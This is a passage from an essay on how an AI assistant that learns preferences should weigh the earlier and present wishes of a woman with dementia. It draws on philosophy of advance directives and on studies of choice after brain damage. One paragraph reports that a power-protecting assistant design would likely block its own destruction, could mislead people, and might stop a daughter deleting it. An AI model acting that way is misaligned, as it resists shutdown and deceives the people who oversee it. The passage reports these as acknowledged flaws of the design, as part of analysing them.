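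Squaring the probability that she gets what she wants gives more weight to reliability. A menu of two dishes from which she gets the one she wants 80 per cent of the time gives her about a third of a bit, the same as a menu of eight from which she gets it only 40 per cent of the time. Heitzig and Potham show that the system would therefore limit the number of options according to how well the person chooses. If the dish she wants is worth 1 point more to her than the others, the best menu under their formula has about six dishes at a choice noise of 0.5 and about two at a noise of 1. Many carers also limit the options, by holding up two plates for the person to choose from.

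The design also handles simple slips well. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and the system asks her to confirm once before it obeys. If her slips are independent, this raises the chance that it carries out the order she meant from 90 to about 99 per cent. If she makes too many slips, the system asks for fewer confirmations, because she would often fail to confirm a correct order. Confirmation doesn't help when the same gap in memory causes every answer, as with Ruth's refusals of the care home.

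The system gives priority to whoever has the least power. With one possible setting for inequality, no gain in power for three other people who have at least one bit each can justify taking away a person's last bit. That would protect Ruth's choice between two suppers from a care home that wanted to reduce its staff's work.

This system doesn't estimate Ruth's goals, so it can offer her both dishes without first determining whether she is really a vegetarian, and it has no estimate of her wishes to weigh against her choice. It does need a model of how she would behave if she had a given goal, including how often she would make mistakes, and observing her choices is not enough to build that model.

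Heitzig and Potham have so far analysed their design only in simple models, and they call for independent attempts to find its faults. They acknowledge some troubling consequences. The system would usually let people pause it but would probably prevent them from destroying it, because that would permanently end its help. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them achieve their goals. An assistant designed to protect Ruth's power could therefore prevent her daughter from deleting it.

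When a patient is in a coma, protecting her power and respecting her values can require opposite decisions. She gains nothing from having more options while she can't act, but she would regain power if she recovered. The system would therefore tend to favour any treatment that offered a chance of recovery, even if she had said for years that she would refuse it.

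## Philosophical arguments: earlier wishes or present ones

Lawyers first developed advance directives for patients who had lost consciousness and so had no present wishes that could conflict with their earlier ones. Dementia is harder because the patient is awake and may now want something else. Philosophers have debated such patients mostly using the case of a woman called Margo.

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in what looked like random order, and he thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed her case in his book *Life's Dominion* (1993). As Carter (2022) retells it in *Advance Directives*, Dworkin imagined that before her illness Margo had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia.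 In this imagined case, she now needs that treatment and is plainly enjoying her life. Dworkin concluded that her doctors should follow the directive and let her die.

### Dworkin's two arguments

*Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986) describes two ways of looking at a patient with dementia, either as she is now or in the light of her whole life, of which dementia is only the last stage. What is best for her now may not make her life better overall.

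He later explained this by distinguishing two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests are interests in what one values becoming real, whether or not one experiences it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sailor who wants his beautiful wooden boat preserved, which other people can still do for his sake after he dies. Satisfying an adult's childhood interest in playing with dolls does her no good, because that interest was in an enjoyment she can no longer have. Ruth's pleasure in a sausage is experiential. Avoiding meat may have been a critical interest, if she thought that eating animals would make her life worse and not just make her meals less pleasant.

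Dworkin's argument from welfare is that Margo can no longer form a view about what would make her life good as a whole, so her last view still applies. Saving her would make her life worse by the standard she set for it.

Dworkin starts his argument from autonomy by asking why anyone should respect other people's choices. One answer, which he calls the evidentiary view, is that each person generally knows her own interests best. The off-switch game is built on a very similar assumption, since the robot defers because the person knows what the plan is worth to her. Dworkin rejects the evidentiary view because people often choose against their own interests, as many smokers do, and we still think the choice is theirs. He holds that respect for autonomy protects people's capacity to live by their own sense of what matters, even when they choose badly. This would explain why a machine that is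 70 per cent confident shouldn't overrule a competent woman who is right 60 per cent of the time.

A harsher consequence is that if Margo has lost that capacity, following her present choices no longer protects it, and she last used it when she wrote her directive. *Precedent Autonomy* (1999) quotes Dworkin's conclusion that a competent person's decisions about her future care bind others even when she later wants something different.

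This argument supports John in keeping meat off his mother's plate, as she asked him to. It gives Ruth's assistant much less guidance, because Ruth left no such instruction. The welfare argument might still apply to her, since it depends on convictions rather than instructions.

A clinician's finding that Ruth can't decide about the care home isn't enough for either argument to apply. Dworkin requires a much more general loss, of the ability to act from any genuine preference, conviction or sense of self. Ruth can't weigh the risk of falls against keeping her kitchen, but she may still have convictions and be able to live by some of them. An assistant that switched to her earlier values after one failed assessment would give them authority sooner than Dworkin does. Even after a general loss, the assistant would find no conviction about care homes in her record. Someone would have to work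 out whether she would have minded leaving her house more than exhausting her daughters.

### Dresser and Jaworska defend the present patient

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied that a surrogate's decision can affect only the present and the future. In her view, it may be sad that Margo's old interests went unfulfilled, but nobody can change that now, so the surrogate should focus on the patient's present interests. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, quotes her as calling it "nonsense" to claim that dignity, privacy and bodily integrity affect the well-being of many severely impaired patients.

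Dworkin can answer that Dresser's point applies to dolls but not to boats. Some past interests can still be satisfied, and he thinks they remain the patient's most important interests as long as she is the same individual. Dresser's second objection, which he finds harder to answer, is that healthy people may be badly wrong about what life with dementia will be like, and that an instruction based on a wrong prediction deserves less weight. In Dworkin's story, Margo signed her directive without knowing that she would be so happy.

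Dresser's approach favours giving Ruth the sausage if she enjoys it and it does her no harm. It doesn't automatically favour leaving her at home, because it is based on her present interests, which can differ from her present wishes. A surrogate who thought the falls were worse for her than the distress of moving might decide to move her despite her objections.

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts most of Dworkin's framework but disputes his claim that patients like Margo can't form critical interests of their own. She argues that many people with dementia still value things, and that valuing differs from merely wanting. Someone who values something thinks she is right to value it and that it matters apart from how it feels to her, and her sense of her own worth depends partly on living up to it. A person can value things in this way without a view of her life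 as a whole.

Jaworska also separates having values from being able to act on them. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may be convinced that helping others is good but be too confused to help anyone. Jaworska holds that this patient's present values still have authority, and that part of the surrogate's job is to help the patient act on them. In later work she set an even lower requirement, the ability to care about something in a sustained way.

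Jaworska's view gives Ruth's resistance to the care home more weight than Dresser's does. If Ruth says that she has always looked after herself and would be ashamed to have strangers do it, she is expressing a value, and her family should seriously consider handrails and a night carer before they think about moving her. Her wish for a sausage isn't a value, because she wouldn't think it a mistake to stop liking sausages. But on Jaworska's view, only Ruth's present outlook has authority for as long as she values anything at all, so her earlier vegetarianism no longer counts and there is no reason to refuse her the sausage.

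Choosing may also matter when the choice expresses no value. In her reply to Dworkin, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that a key point of autonomy is to control one's experiences through one's own choices. Ruth does this when she points at a plate and gets it. *Advance decisions in dementia* similarly argues that people with dementia keep some right to make their own choices now, because doing so gives them a sense of liberty. Dworkin could reply that exercising one's will is less important than living by one's convictions. That may be true, but it only justifies giving the exercise of will less weight, not ignoring it.

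### Values that a person lost without giving them up

Franklin-Hall thinks Dworkin and Jaworska are both wrong to give all the authority to either a person's earlier outlook or their present one. The two disagree only about when authority passes from one outlook to the other.

He shows the problem with this through Ms. Bell, an invented woman with fairly advanced dementia who happily gives her family heirlooms to neighbours, though keeping them in the family used to mean a lot to her. If at 85 she no longer cares about the heirlooms but still cares about making people happy, then on Jaworska's view her old wish is now irrelevant to her interests. If by 88 she can't care about anything, her old wish counts again. It seems odd that the importance of the heirlooms should vanish for three years and come back. An assistant that planned ahead would have to start hiding them from her at 85, for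 the sake of an interest she wouldn't have until 88.

Franklin-Hall proposes to treat each value separately. When a healthy person changes her values, others go by the new ones because her later judgement replaces her earlier one. This holds even if she drifted away from an old ideal without thinking about it, as long as she could still understand what she once saw in it. Franklin-Hall calls this being "answerable" for the change, meaning that it makes sense to ask her why she changed. He imagines Don, a committed bachelor who finds himself a contented husband and father. Don's old outlook now seems alien to him, but he can still see its appeal, so he has revised it.

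Franklin-Hall argues that someone who can no longer grasp an old value because of dementia has not revised it. He quotes Dennis McKerlie's remark about such a patient that "the disease changed her mind". The old value therefore remains hers, as what Franklin-Hall calls an enduring interest, and counts alongside whatever she cares about now. He calls this the Revision Model. The bioethicist Karin Jongsma similarly distinguishes losing values from choosing new ones.

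However, a person can lose her grasp of the reasons for an old value and form a new attachment at the same time. Ruth may have lost her grasp of the case against eating animals and, in the same year, come to love eating with the other women at a day centre, whatever is served. The loss explains why she stopped refusing meat, but it doesn't make the new attachment any less hers. The Revision Model can accept this because it counts both the loss and the attachment, unlike a rule that sides with the earlier self after any loss.

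Anyone applying the model to Ruth's supper first has to talk to her. If she says that she used to think eating meat was cruel but has stopped worrying about it, she has revised her view and can have the sausage. If her old reasons no longer make sense to her, even when her daughter explains them gently, her vegetarianism may still count.

Whether a value lasts after someone loses capacity depends on what kind of value it is. Franklin-Hall lists several kinds that can last, including projects, family ties, and wishes about how others treat us. He also includes personal ideals, except those that work like ordinary moral standards, because such standards don't apply to someone who is no longer accountable for what she does. If Ruth avoided meat because she thought it wrong for anyone to eat it, her principle gives little reason to refuse her a sausage now, since she can't be blamed for eating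 it. Whoever buys it is still accountable. But if never eating animals was part of the person she wanted to be, her ideal can outlast her understanding of it. It resembles Franklin-Hall's example of a man who wants to stay faithful to his wedding vows even if he forgets that he is married.

If it does, and she still wants the sausage, Franklin-Hall asks us to imagine Ruth as she was just before her illness, watching her present self with sympathy. We tell her that she is about to take this woman's place and ask what she would want. She might insist on the lentils, or she might say that the old woman should have the sausage. The surrogate or the assistant is then back to estimating a decision that Ruth never made, and Infante and colleagues' doubt applies again, because she may have had no settled answer.

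His model is more useful for sorting out the considerations about the care home. People value many activities only while they can do them well. If Ruth's pride in running her own house was like that, it has lapsed and is no reason against the move. Her present attachment to the house is still a reason against it, and her falls are a reason for it. Franklin-Hall doesn't claim that the model settles such cases, because he considers only what is good for a person, not her right to run her own life. He adds that serving an enduring interest may not be justified if it does her significant harm.

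### No neutral point in time

The Revision Model assumes that an observer can tell whether someone lost a value or outgrew it. The philosopher Emily Walsh doubts this, because living with dementia may teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand. Paul, in *Whose Preferences?*, agrees that dementia can be a "transformative experience", one that people can't properly imagine in advance and that changes what they care about. Her other examples include having a first child and gaining sight after lifelong blindness.

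Paul describes a Mrs. Black, who when well did not want life-prolonging treatment if she could no longer recognise her family. She now can't recognise them, is content, and wants the treatment. In Paul's description, she has no higher-order preference that could settle the conflict. Paul concludes that there is "no temporally neutral fact" about what she prefers, only what she preferred before and what she prefers after. Families who can't reconcile the two shouldn't blame themselves, because there was nothing they failed to find out.

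If Paul is right, an assistant's report that Ruth has a 90 per cent chance of refusing meat is incomplete unless it says whether it describes the earlier or the present Ruth. Even if the assistant could establish with certainty that the earlier Ruth would refuse meat and the present Ruth accepts it, that would not determine what Ruth prefers. More data would make both facts clearer but would not resolve the conflict between them. The care home considers only her present preference, so for it Paul's conflict between two selves doesn't arise.

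Some people do form preferences about which self should prevail. Franklin-Hall imagines someone who says, "Just let me be who I am at that time," and he would treat that wish as a lasting value in itself. Paul could reply that it is one more preference of the earlier self. Franklin-Hall also thinks Walsh is too pessimistic about causes. If a devoted grandmother no longer recognises her grandchildren, hardly anyone would say she has changed her mind about how much they matter.

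His reply is persuasive for the grandmother but less so for Ruth, because people with intact minds often start eating meat again. Paul denies only that there is a timeless fact about what Mrs. Black prefers. There could still be a fact about how her doctors should treat her, which might depend on how much she would suffer or on what rights she has.

### Which of her wishes are authentic

Carter thinks surrogates should ask the same question about every patient, namely what the patient would authentically prefer, judging by the patient's past decisions and present settled dispositions. Dworkin also cares about authenticity, but for him an authentic life has an overall integrity, with a character and commitments that form one coherent story. Carter objects that illness and family tragedy disrupt most people's stories, and that people often have good reason to change. For example, Carter sang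 in a band at eighteen and was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a musical career, but lost that certainty after realizing that the music was bad.

A defender of Dworkin might compare dementia to a powerful hallucinogen. Values that someone expresses only under the drug don't seem to be really hers. Carter sees the force of this comparison, but part of that force comes from the fact that the drug wears off, and the person may then be horrified by what others let her do. Someone with dementia will not recover and look back on her choices in this way.

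Carter replaces integrity with authenticity, adapting the philosopher John Christman's view of it as non-alienation. Roughly, a preference is a person's own if it doesn't feel foreign to her. Margo isn't alienated from her enjoyment of her days, so Carter holds that she has an authentic preference to go on living, and that the surrogate should overrule the directive when the treatment is painless and would save her life.

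On this test, the assistant can learn little about Ruth from a single request for meat at the end of a tiring day. Six months of contentedly eating sausages looks like a settled disposition, even if the earlier Ruth would have hated it. She has also steadily refused the care home, but someone would need to find out whether she objects to the home itself or is frightened by any mention of change.

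For harder cases, Carter turns to the theory of freedom as non-domination, which holds that people are free when nobody has unchecked power over them. On this view, directives still have a place as long as others can overrule them for good reason. The theory matters more for the care home than for supper, because the move would put Ruth in other people's power for most of the day. A trial stay, with an advocate who can challenge it, would leave her less exposed to that power than a permanent move that her daughter and the assistant arranged on their own. The theory also counts against letting the assistant alone decide which of Ruth's wishes are authentic, since neither she nor anyone else could easily contest the decision.

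### Whether the later patient is the same person

On a more radical argument, there is no conflict because the two sets of wishes belong to different people. On the psychological account of personal identity, a person continues to exist through links of memory, belief and character. If dementia breaks enough of those links, the person who signed the directive no longer exists, and the patient is someone else. Dresser used this argument in 1986. If it applies to Ruth, her earlier vegetarianism has no more bearing on what she should be fed now than another person's would.

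The argument depends on a disputed theory, and it applies to few patients even if the theory is true. Franklin-Hall points out that people often lose a value while keeping enough memory and personality to be the same person. Ruth knows her daughters and still tells her old jokes, so asking for a sausage does not make her someone else. Decline is also usually gradual, so it is hard to say when one person ended and the next began. And if Ruth really had become a new person, she would have no obvious claim to the old Ruth's house or pension, and the daughters would owe her no more than they owe a stranger. Few people who like the argument's conclusion about directives would accept these consequences.

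It also might not free the later patient from the directive. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock accept that one person may not run another's life. But they think someone who turns into a being without the capacities of a person keeps something like a property right over that being, much as people may decide what happens to their own corpses. Unlike a corpse, though, Margo can feel enjoyment and fear, so the comparison needs more defence than it usually gets.

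Jeff McMahan argues that a person's self-interested concern for her own future or past should weaken as her psychological links to it weaken. He does not claim that anyone has been replaced. An engineer could write this as a discount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping to her old principle is worth 5 points to the earlier Ruth, the sausage is worth 2 to the present one, and the links between them are at 30 per cent of full strength. The principle then counts for 1.5 points, which favours giving her the sausage. At 50 per cent it counts for 2.5, which favours the lentils. Nobody has a scale for measuring such links.

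McMahan himself doesn't reason this way about the hardest cases. When a patient has lost the capacities of a person, he gives priority to the earlier self, partly because he thinks the patient has only a weak interest in living on. Jaworska disagrees. She argues that a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of a good life, whereas survival is vital to the present patient.

### Whether an abandoned preference can still benefit her

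Any theory on which people fare well when they get what they want needs a rule for whether past desires count. Counting them all leads to strange results. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old who decides that he wants to ride a roller-coaster on his fiftieth birthday. At fifty he hates the idea, and it is hard to believe that the ride would be good for him. If desires also counted for more the longer someone held them, old ones would often outweigh new ones. Franklin-Hall gives the example of a man, now permanently unconscious, who for decades wanted doctors to prolong his life no matter what, but changed his mind last year. Counting by duration would keep him alive against his latest decision. A learning program that ignores the dates of Ruth's orders has the same fault, because she ordered lentils for years and has ordered sausages for only months.

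Counting no past preferences avoids these results. One reason to count none is the belief that nothing can affect a person's welfare unless she experiences it as good or bad. Many philosophers reject this belief because of Thomas Nagel's example of a man whose friends treat him kindly to his face but betray and ridicule him behind his back.

Jennifer Hawkins has a version of this view that can account for the betrayed man. She holds that something benefits a person directly only if they respond well to it at the time, or would if they knew about it. The betrayal harms the man because he would be hurt if he found out. An assistant could come close to applying this test to Ruth by telling her that her supper contains no meat. By this test, keeping to her old principle does her some good if she is pleased and none if she is indifferent.

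Franklin-Hall replies with the story of Jay, who longs for his daughter's forgiveness. She leaves him a message forgiving him, but he is so ill when he hears it that it only annoys him, and he dies without recovering. Hawkins's view implies that the forgiveness did him no good. Franklin-Hall thinks this makes welfare depend too much on passing moods. He would judge Jay's welfare by Jay's stable outlook instead, and he thinks it takes only a small further argument to include values that a patient never revised.

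The step from Jay's case to Ruth's may be longer than Franklin-Hall suggests, because Jay's illness hides an attitude that he still has and that would return if he felt better, whereas Ruth's dementia may have destroyed hers. Franklin-Hall accepts that someone could tie welfare to a person's stable outlook and still count only the outlook she has now. Against this view he offers cases such as destroying the manuscript of a man's last book after the man has forgotten writing it, which does seem to wrong him. But destroying it would seem almost as wrong if the man were dead, so the example may show that others owe something to his past work without showing that he is now worse off.

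Krister Bykvist argues on grounds of fairness that past preferences should count only where no present preference opposes them. On this view, Ruth's past vegetarianism would not count while she is asking for meat. But if she fell into a coma and needed a feeding tube, her vegetarianism would be a reason to choose a plant-based formula.

Philosophers who think that old values still matter need not let them outweigh everything else. Franklin-Hall denies that the smallest gain in a critical interest is worth more than avoiding intense and lasting pain. If refusing Ruth the sausage distresses her every evening, she certainly suffers, while the refusal benefits her only if a disputed theory of welfare is right.

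### What a value learner would have to keep

Each position asks for a different kind of memory.

| Position | What the system stores | What it gives weight to | What it discards or ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Directives and convictions from when she could judge her life as a whole | Those convictions, once she has lost the ability to live by any | Present wishes that conflict with them |
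| Dresser | What pleases, hurts and frightens her now | Her present and future experience | The vegetarian years, except as clues to what she enjoys |
| Jaworska | Signs of what she still thinks important, as opposed to what she likes | Her present values, for as long as she has any | Earlier values, but only until then |
| Franklin-Hall | Each earlier value, with her reasons and its conditions, and whether she could still understand it when she dropped it | Unrevised values alongside present ones | Values that she revised or that no longer apply |
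| Paul | Preferences labelled by time | Nothing that the preferences alone can settle | Any single figure for "what Ruth prefers" |
| Carter | Past decisions and long-running present dispositions | Settled preferences that she doesn't find foreign | Passing wants, and directives that her settled preferences contradict |
| Identity argument | The point at which a new person began | Only the later person's interests | Everything earlier, as someone else's data |

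Ruth's orders provide little of the information in the second column. They don't show, for example, whether she wanted her principle to hold if she forgot it. The assistant could have asked her that while she was well. When she first ordered a sausage, it could also have asked why she wanted it, since she may still have been able to explain. Franklin-Hall thinks that, except in the most severe cases, nobody can reasonably infer an enduring interest without having talked to the person about her past outlook.

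Deleting the old record would be risky on most of these views. Jaworska gives Ruth's earlier values no weight while Ruth still values anything, but they regain their authority if Ruth stops valuing things altogether, so a system that followed Jaworska would have to keep the record.

None of these philosophers discounts a preference simply because it is old. A learning system that gives recent choices more weight does this whether Ruth has changed her mind or lost the ability to change it.

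## Measurements of how choices change as capacity declines

A designer deciding how far to trust Ruth's recent orders needs to know how dementia changes people's choices. Experiments on people with brain injuries, and the credit records of people who later developed dementia, suggest that the changes can be much subtler than a shift to random choices. An assistant could detect random choices and call for help, but a learning system would treat some of the subtler changes as an ordinary change of taste.

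### Inconsistent or only changeable

Activity in the ventromedial frontal lobe, a region low behind the forehead, tracks how much a person values the things on offer. In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) tested people with damage there using GARP, economists' test of whether choices are consistent. Damage made violations more likely. The options were real food items, according to *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed* (2012), so the task was similar to an everyday choice about what to eat.

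Healthy people violate GARP too. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, a brain-imaging experiment where people chose between lotteries, every healthy participant violated it at least once. An assistant that treated any violation as a sign of incapacity would have flagged all of them.

A higher rate of violations also has two possible explanations. Suppose Ruth picks soup over an omelette, an omelette over salad, and then salad over soup. She may reliably choose salad over soup, so that no ranking of the three meals fits her choices. Or she may usually prefer soup to salad and have chosen differently this time.

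In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) separated these explanations by asking the same questions many times. They tested 13 people with ventromedial frontal damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe, and 20 healthy people of similar age and education. Each person repeatedly chose between two artworks, two chocolate bars or two gambles. Each category had five items, which made 10 possible pairs, and each pair came up 15 times.

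Their test assumes that a person always chooses by some ranking, but that the ranking can differ from one choice to the next. This limits how often she can choose each option. For any three options X, Y and Z:

P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1

If Ruth picks soup over an omelette 80 per cent of the time, and an omelette over salad 80 per cent of the time, she must pick soup over salad at least 60 per cent of the time, because the first two preferences must both hold at once at least that often. With five items, only 5 per cent of all possible sets of percentages satisfy limits of this kind.

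None of the 13 patients significantly broke the limits in any category. Healthy people did so in five of their 60 tests, four of which involved gambles. But the patients' choices were less steady. One patient chose the artwork that ranked higher in their own overall ordering between 53 and 73 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Yu and colleagues also fitted a model in which a decision builds up gradually, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. The fluctuations were larger in the patients (0.12, against 0.09 in the healthy group and 0.07 in people with other frontal damage), and no other part of the model differed between the groups.

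In a separate set of choices, where each pair appeared only once, the patients went against their own overall ranking 9.9 per cent of the time and the healthy group 5.7 per cent. People with other frontal damage did so 9.1 per cent of the time, which Yu and colleagues had not expected. A review of this research, *Economic and social values in the brain*, describes such effects of ventromedial damage as small and not always present.

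This is mildly encouraging for an engineer, because larger fluctuations are roughly what a higher choice noise (β) represents. But the test is easy to pass. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would pass, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1. So would someone whose values had changed completely halfway through, provided that both halves covered the same pairs equally often, because the test doesn't use dates and the whole record would fit a mixture of two rankings. Ruth's ten-year record would probably fail GARP but could pass this test. Passing shows only that a person's choices fit some mixture of rankings, which doesn't establish that she has a settled preference now.

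The participants also differed from Ruth. A stroke, a haemorrhage or the removal of a tumour had damaged their brains, usually years earlier, and the damage was not spreading. All of them gave informed consent, so they presumably had the capacity to decide whether to take part.

### How much noise a damaged memory adds

Alzheimer's disease typically damages the hippocampus, which is essential for memory. In *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions*, Enkavi, Weber and colleagues (2017) studied people whose epilepsy involved damage to the same structure. They compared 31 of these patients with 30 people whose epilepsy arose outside the temporal lobe, and with 30 healthy people. Participants chose between pairs of familiar candy bars and, as a control, picked the larger of two numbers.

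| Group | Circular choices, candy bars | Circular choices, numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged hippocampus | 6.07% | 0.50% |
| Other epilepsy | 3.37% | 1.00% |
| Healthy | 2.75% | 0.14% |

These are percentages of all sets of three options. The three choices within a set can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular, so a person choosing at random would score 25 per cent.

A rough calculation turns these figures into error rates. If a person picks the option she likes less with probability e, and e is the same for every pair, three choices form a circle with probability e(1 − e). A score of 6.07 per cent then implies errors in about 6.5 per cent of choices, and a score of 2.75 per cent implies errors in about 2.8 per cent. If the gaps in value are the same, β in the standard noisy-choice formula is about a third higher for the patients. The engineer who raised β tenfold after Ruth's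 capacity assessment assumed a much larger change.

However, nobody should simply copy the lower figure into Ruth's assistant. Enkavi and colleagues tested people with epilepsy, and among the 16 whose scans they could analyse, patients with more damage made more circular choices. Advanced dementia may therefore add much more noise. The calculation also assumes that each person's values are fixed, which is in doubt for Ruth.

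Enkavi and colleagues checked whether healthy people did better just by remembering their earlier answers. Circles became more common when the three choices were further apart, but to the same extent in all groups, which is evidence against that explanation. They suggest that people use long-term memories of eating a candy bar to work out how much they want it, and that damage makes those memories harder to reach. They acknowledge that the number task was much easier, so the patients might just have trouble with hard choices. If the memory explanation is right, Ruth's preference for a dish may become less reliable as she loses her memories of eating it, even though she picks the dish that appeals to her each time.

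Response times don't easily reveal the problem. The patients with hippocampal damage were slower than the others, and slow choices were more likely to form circles. But in Yu's experiment, people with ventromedial damage took 4.8 seconds on average to make choices against their own ranking, while healthy people took 6.4. An assistant that flagged slow choices might therefore catch impairment from hippocampal damage but miss impairment from ventromedial damage.

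*Sources of Lower Financial Decision-making Ability at Older Ages* examined more than 4,000 members of a Dutch panel and found significantly lower consistency scores from the age of 63. It found no evidence that growing up in a different era explained the difference. Older people had more trouble using the experiment's interface, but that didn't account for their lower scores. In another GARP experiment, among people aged 65 to 92, age itself made no significant difference, but people with lower grey-matter density in one part of the prefrontal cortex violated GARP more often. Age alone is therefore a poor reason for an assistant to start distrusting someone.

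### Orderly choices that have moved

Studies of people with diagnosed cognitive decline have also measured things other than consistency, such as whether people make advantageous bets. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making Under Ambiguity or Risk in Individuals With Alzheimer's Disease*, gave two gambling games to 29 people with Alzheimer's disease, 36 with mild cognitive impairment (a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia) and 34 healthy older people. In one game players have to discover the odds by drawing cards, and in the other they know the odds of the dice. A person who loses money may be unable to learn the odds, or may understand them and enjoy long shots, so an assistant couldn't tell from a poor score which of these to record.

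*Factors affecting temporal discounting in older adults* (2019) reports that people with mild cognitive impairment discount delayed rewards more steeply than other older people, meaning that a reward loses more of its value to them when they have to wait for it. People with better memory were more patient, but measures of planning and mental flexibility did not predict patience. As its title indicates, *Mapping the brain atrophy mediating increased impatience for reward in frontotemporal dementia* (2026) also found increased impatience. It studied 24 people with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, which damages the frontal lobes early, and 18 healthy people.

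Someone can be impatient and still choose consistently. Suppose that moving to the care home would cause Ruth 6 points of distress now and give her 10 points of safety a year later. If a benefit a year away keeps 90 per cent of its value for her, the safety is worth 9 and she accepts. If that share falls to 40 per cent, the safety is worth 4 and she refuses, though she values safety as much as before. An assistant that assumed a fixed discount rate would conclude that she now cares less about being safe, while one that estimated the rate from her choices would conclude that she has become more impatient. If the reason is that she has trouble imagining next year, neither assistant would discover it.

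Brain damage can even improve a person's score on a test of rationality. In the Allais paradox, many people choose a sure prize over a larger but slightly risky one, then choose the larger prize when both are unlikely, even though this change should not affect their preference under the standard theory. *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox* found less of this inconsistency in patients than in healthy people. One explanation discussed in the paper is that healthy people anticipate regretting the loss of the sure prize, and that the disease weakens this anticipation. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, studied betting in 17 people with damage on one side of the medial prefrontal cortex and one with damage on both sides. Healthy people let their previous bet influence the next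 one, and this kind of bias was weaker in the people with damage.

An assistant that used such tests to decide how much to trust Ruth could therefore trust her more as a disease progressed. Regret may be a mistake under the theory, but a woman who no longer feels any before selling her house has lost a protection she once had.

### Missed payments years before the diagnosis

Credit records cover decades, including the years before anything has gone wrong, whereas laboratory tasks take an hour or two and most people take them only afterwards. In *The Financial Presentation of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias*, Nicholas (2020) linked 20 years of credit records to medical claims for more than 80,000 older Americans living in single households. Late payments, poor credit ratings and withdrawal from credit products were more common up to six years before a diagnosis of dementia. Nicholas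 found no similar pattern before various other illnesses.

*The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders* (Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) used a far larger sample of about 2.4 million people, nearly half a million of whom were later diagnosed with a memory disorder. The researchers matched credit and medical records by social security number and followed people every quarter from 2000 to 2017. They compared each person's finances with that person's own at earlier dates, and used people who were never diagnosed as a comparison group. Missed payments were more common in every quarter of the seven years before diagnosis, and credit scores were lower in every quarter of the last six and a half years. Problems with credit cards appeared first, followed by problems with mortgages up to three years before diagnosis.

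People who lived with a partner were partly protected. The effects were larger among Black Americans, which Gresenz and colleagues attribute partly to later diagnosis. They also report effects two to three times as large as those in an earlier analysis of 81,364 people living alone, and attribute the difference to that analysis's less exact matching of records.

A system that learned from these records could easily mistake the first signs of disease for preferences.

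| What the record shows | What a value learner might infer | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| She misses a card payment | She would rather have the cash than a good credit rating | She forgot the bill |
| Her card is close to its limit | She has come to enjoy spending | She lost track, or someone is taking advantage of her |
| She stops using credit | She has turned against borrowing | She finds the accounts too hard to manage |

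This timing is a problem both for an engineer who fixes β at 1 for all the years before Ruth's diagnosis and for one who freezes the model on the day of the diagnosis. If Ruth was diagnosed this year, seven of the ten years in her record fall within the period in which Gresenz and colleagues found changes. The most recent of those years are probably the worst affected, and many systems would weight them most heavily. The assistant also couldn't rely on Ruth to warn it, because research that Gresenz and colleagues cite has found that older people often underestimate their own decline.

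Discarding all seven years would be a mistake, however. One year before diagnosis, the probability of a missed payment was 1.5 percentage points, or 19.5 per cent, above its baseline. This implies a rise from about 7.7 to about 9.2 per cent, so most of these people were still paying on time in any given quarter. Paying bills also takes planning and memory that choosing between lentils and sausages may not require.

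The same figures show why one missed payment is weak evidence about one person. Suppose 4 per cent of people of Ruth's age are within a year of a diagnosis. If a missed payment is 1.195 times as likely among them, seeing one raises the probability for Ruth only to about 4.7 per cent. An assistant could do better by comparing her with her own past, since a first missed payment in thirty years is more telling than a tenth. Gresenz and colleagues think changes in financial behaviour could help to identify people at risk. If an assistant used them that way, the sensible response would be to suggest a check-up and to mark the recent data as doubtful. It would have no grounds for overruling her. (An assistant that paid all her bills automatically would also remove the evidence.)

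### Wants that arrive with a prescription

Drugs can also change what a person chooses. Dopamine agonists, which relieve the stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease by acting like dopamine in the brain, lead some patients to gamble, shop or eat compulsively. The behaviour often subsides after a doctor reduces the dose or stops the drug, and some patients are then appalled by what they did.

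Suppose Frank, a retired accountant, starts taking such a drug and spends £200 on slot machines every Friday for a year. He can explain the odds better than his doctor. Because his choices are regular, an assistant would estimate a low β and a strong preference for gambling, with more confidence each week. It might start reminding him when the arcade opens. Then his doctor changes the prescription, and within weeks he loses interest and says the gambling was never really him.

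Unlike Ruth's case, Frank's has a start date, an end date and his own judgment of it afterwards. An assistant that knew his prescriptions could have suspected the drug from the first Friday. An assistant that saw only his spending could not have, because his choices were steady, as it would expect from someone who knows what he wants.

Someone could still ask, as Infante and colleagues did about Joe and his cake, why Frank's regret should count for more than his wish. His debts and the sudden onset of the gambling make the answer fairly easy here. But suppose the drug had also led him to take up painting, and he was glad of it before and after the change. A rule that discarded everything he chose while taking the drug would discard the painting along with the gambling. The prescription gives the assistant a reason to ask Frank about each new interest, and he can answer.

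### Finding the preferences that remain

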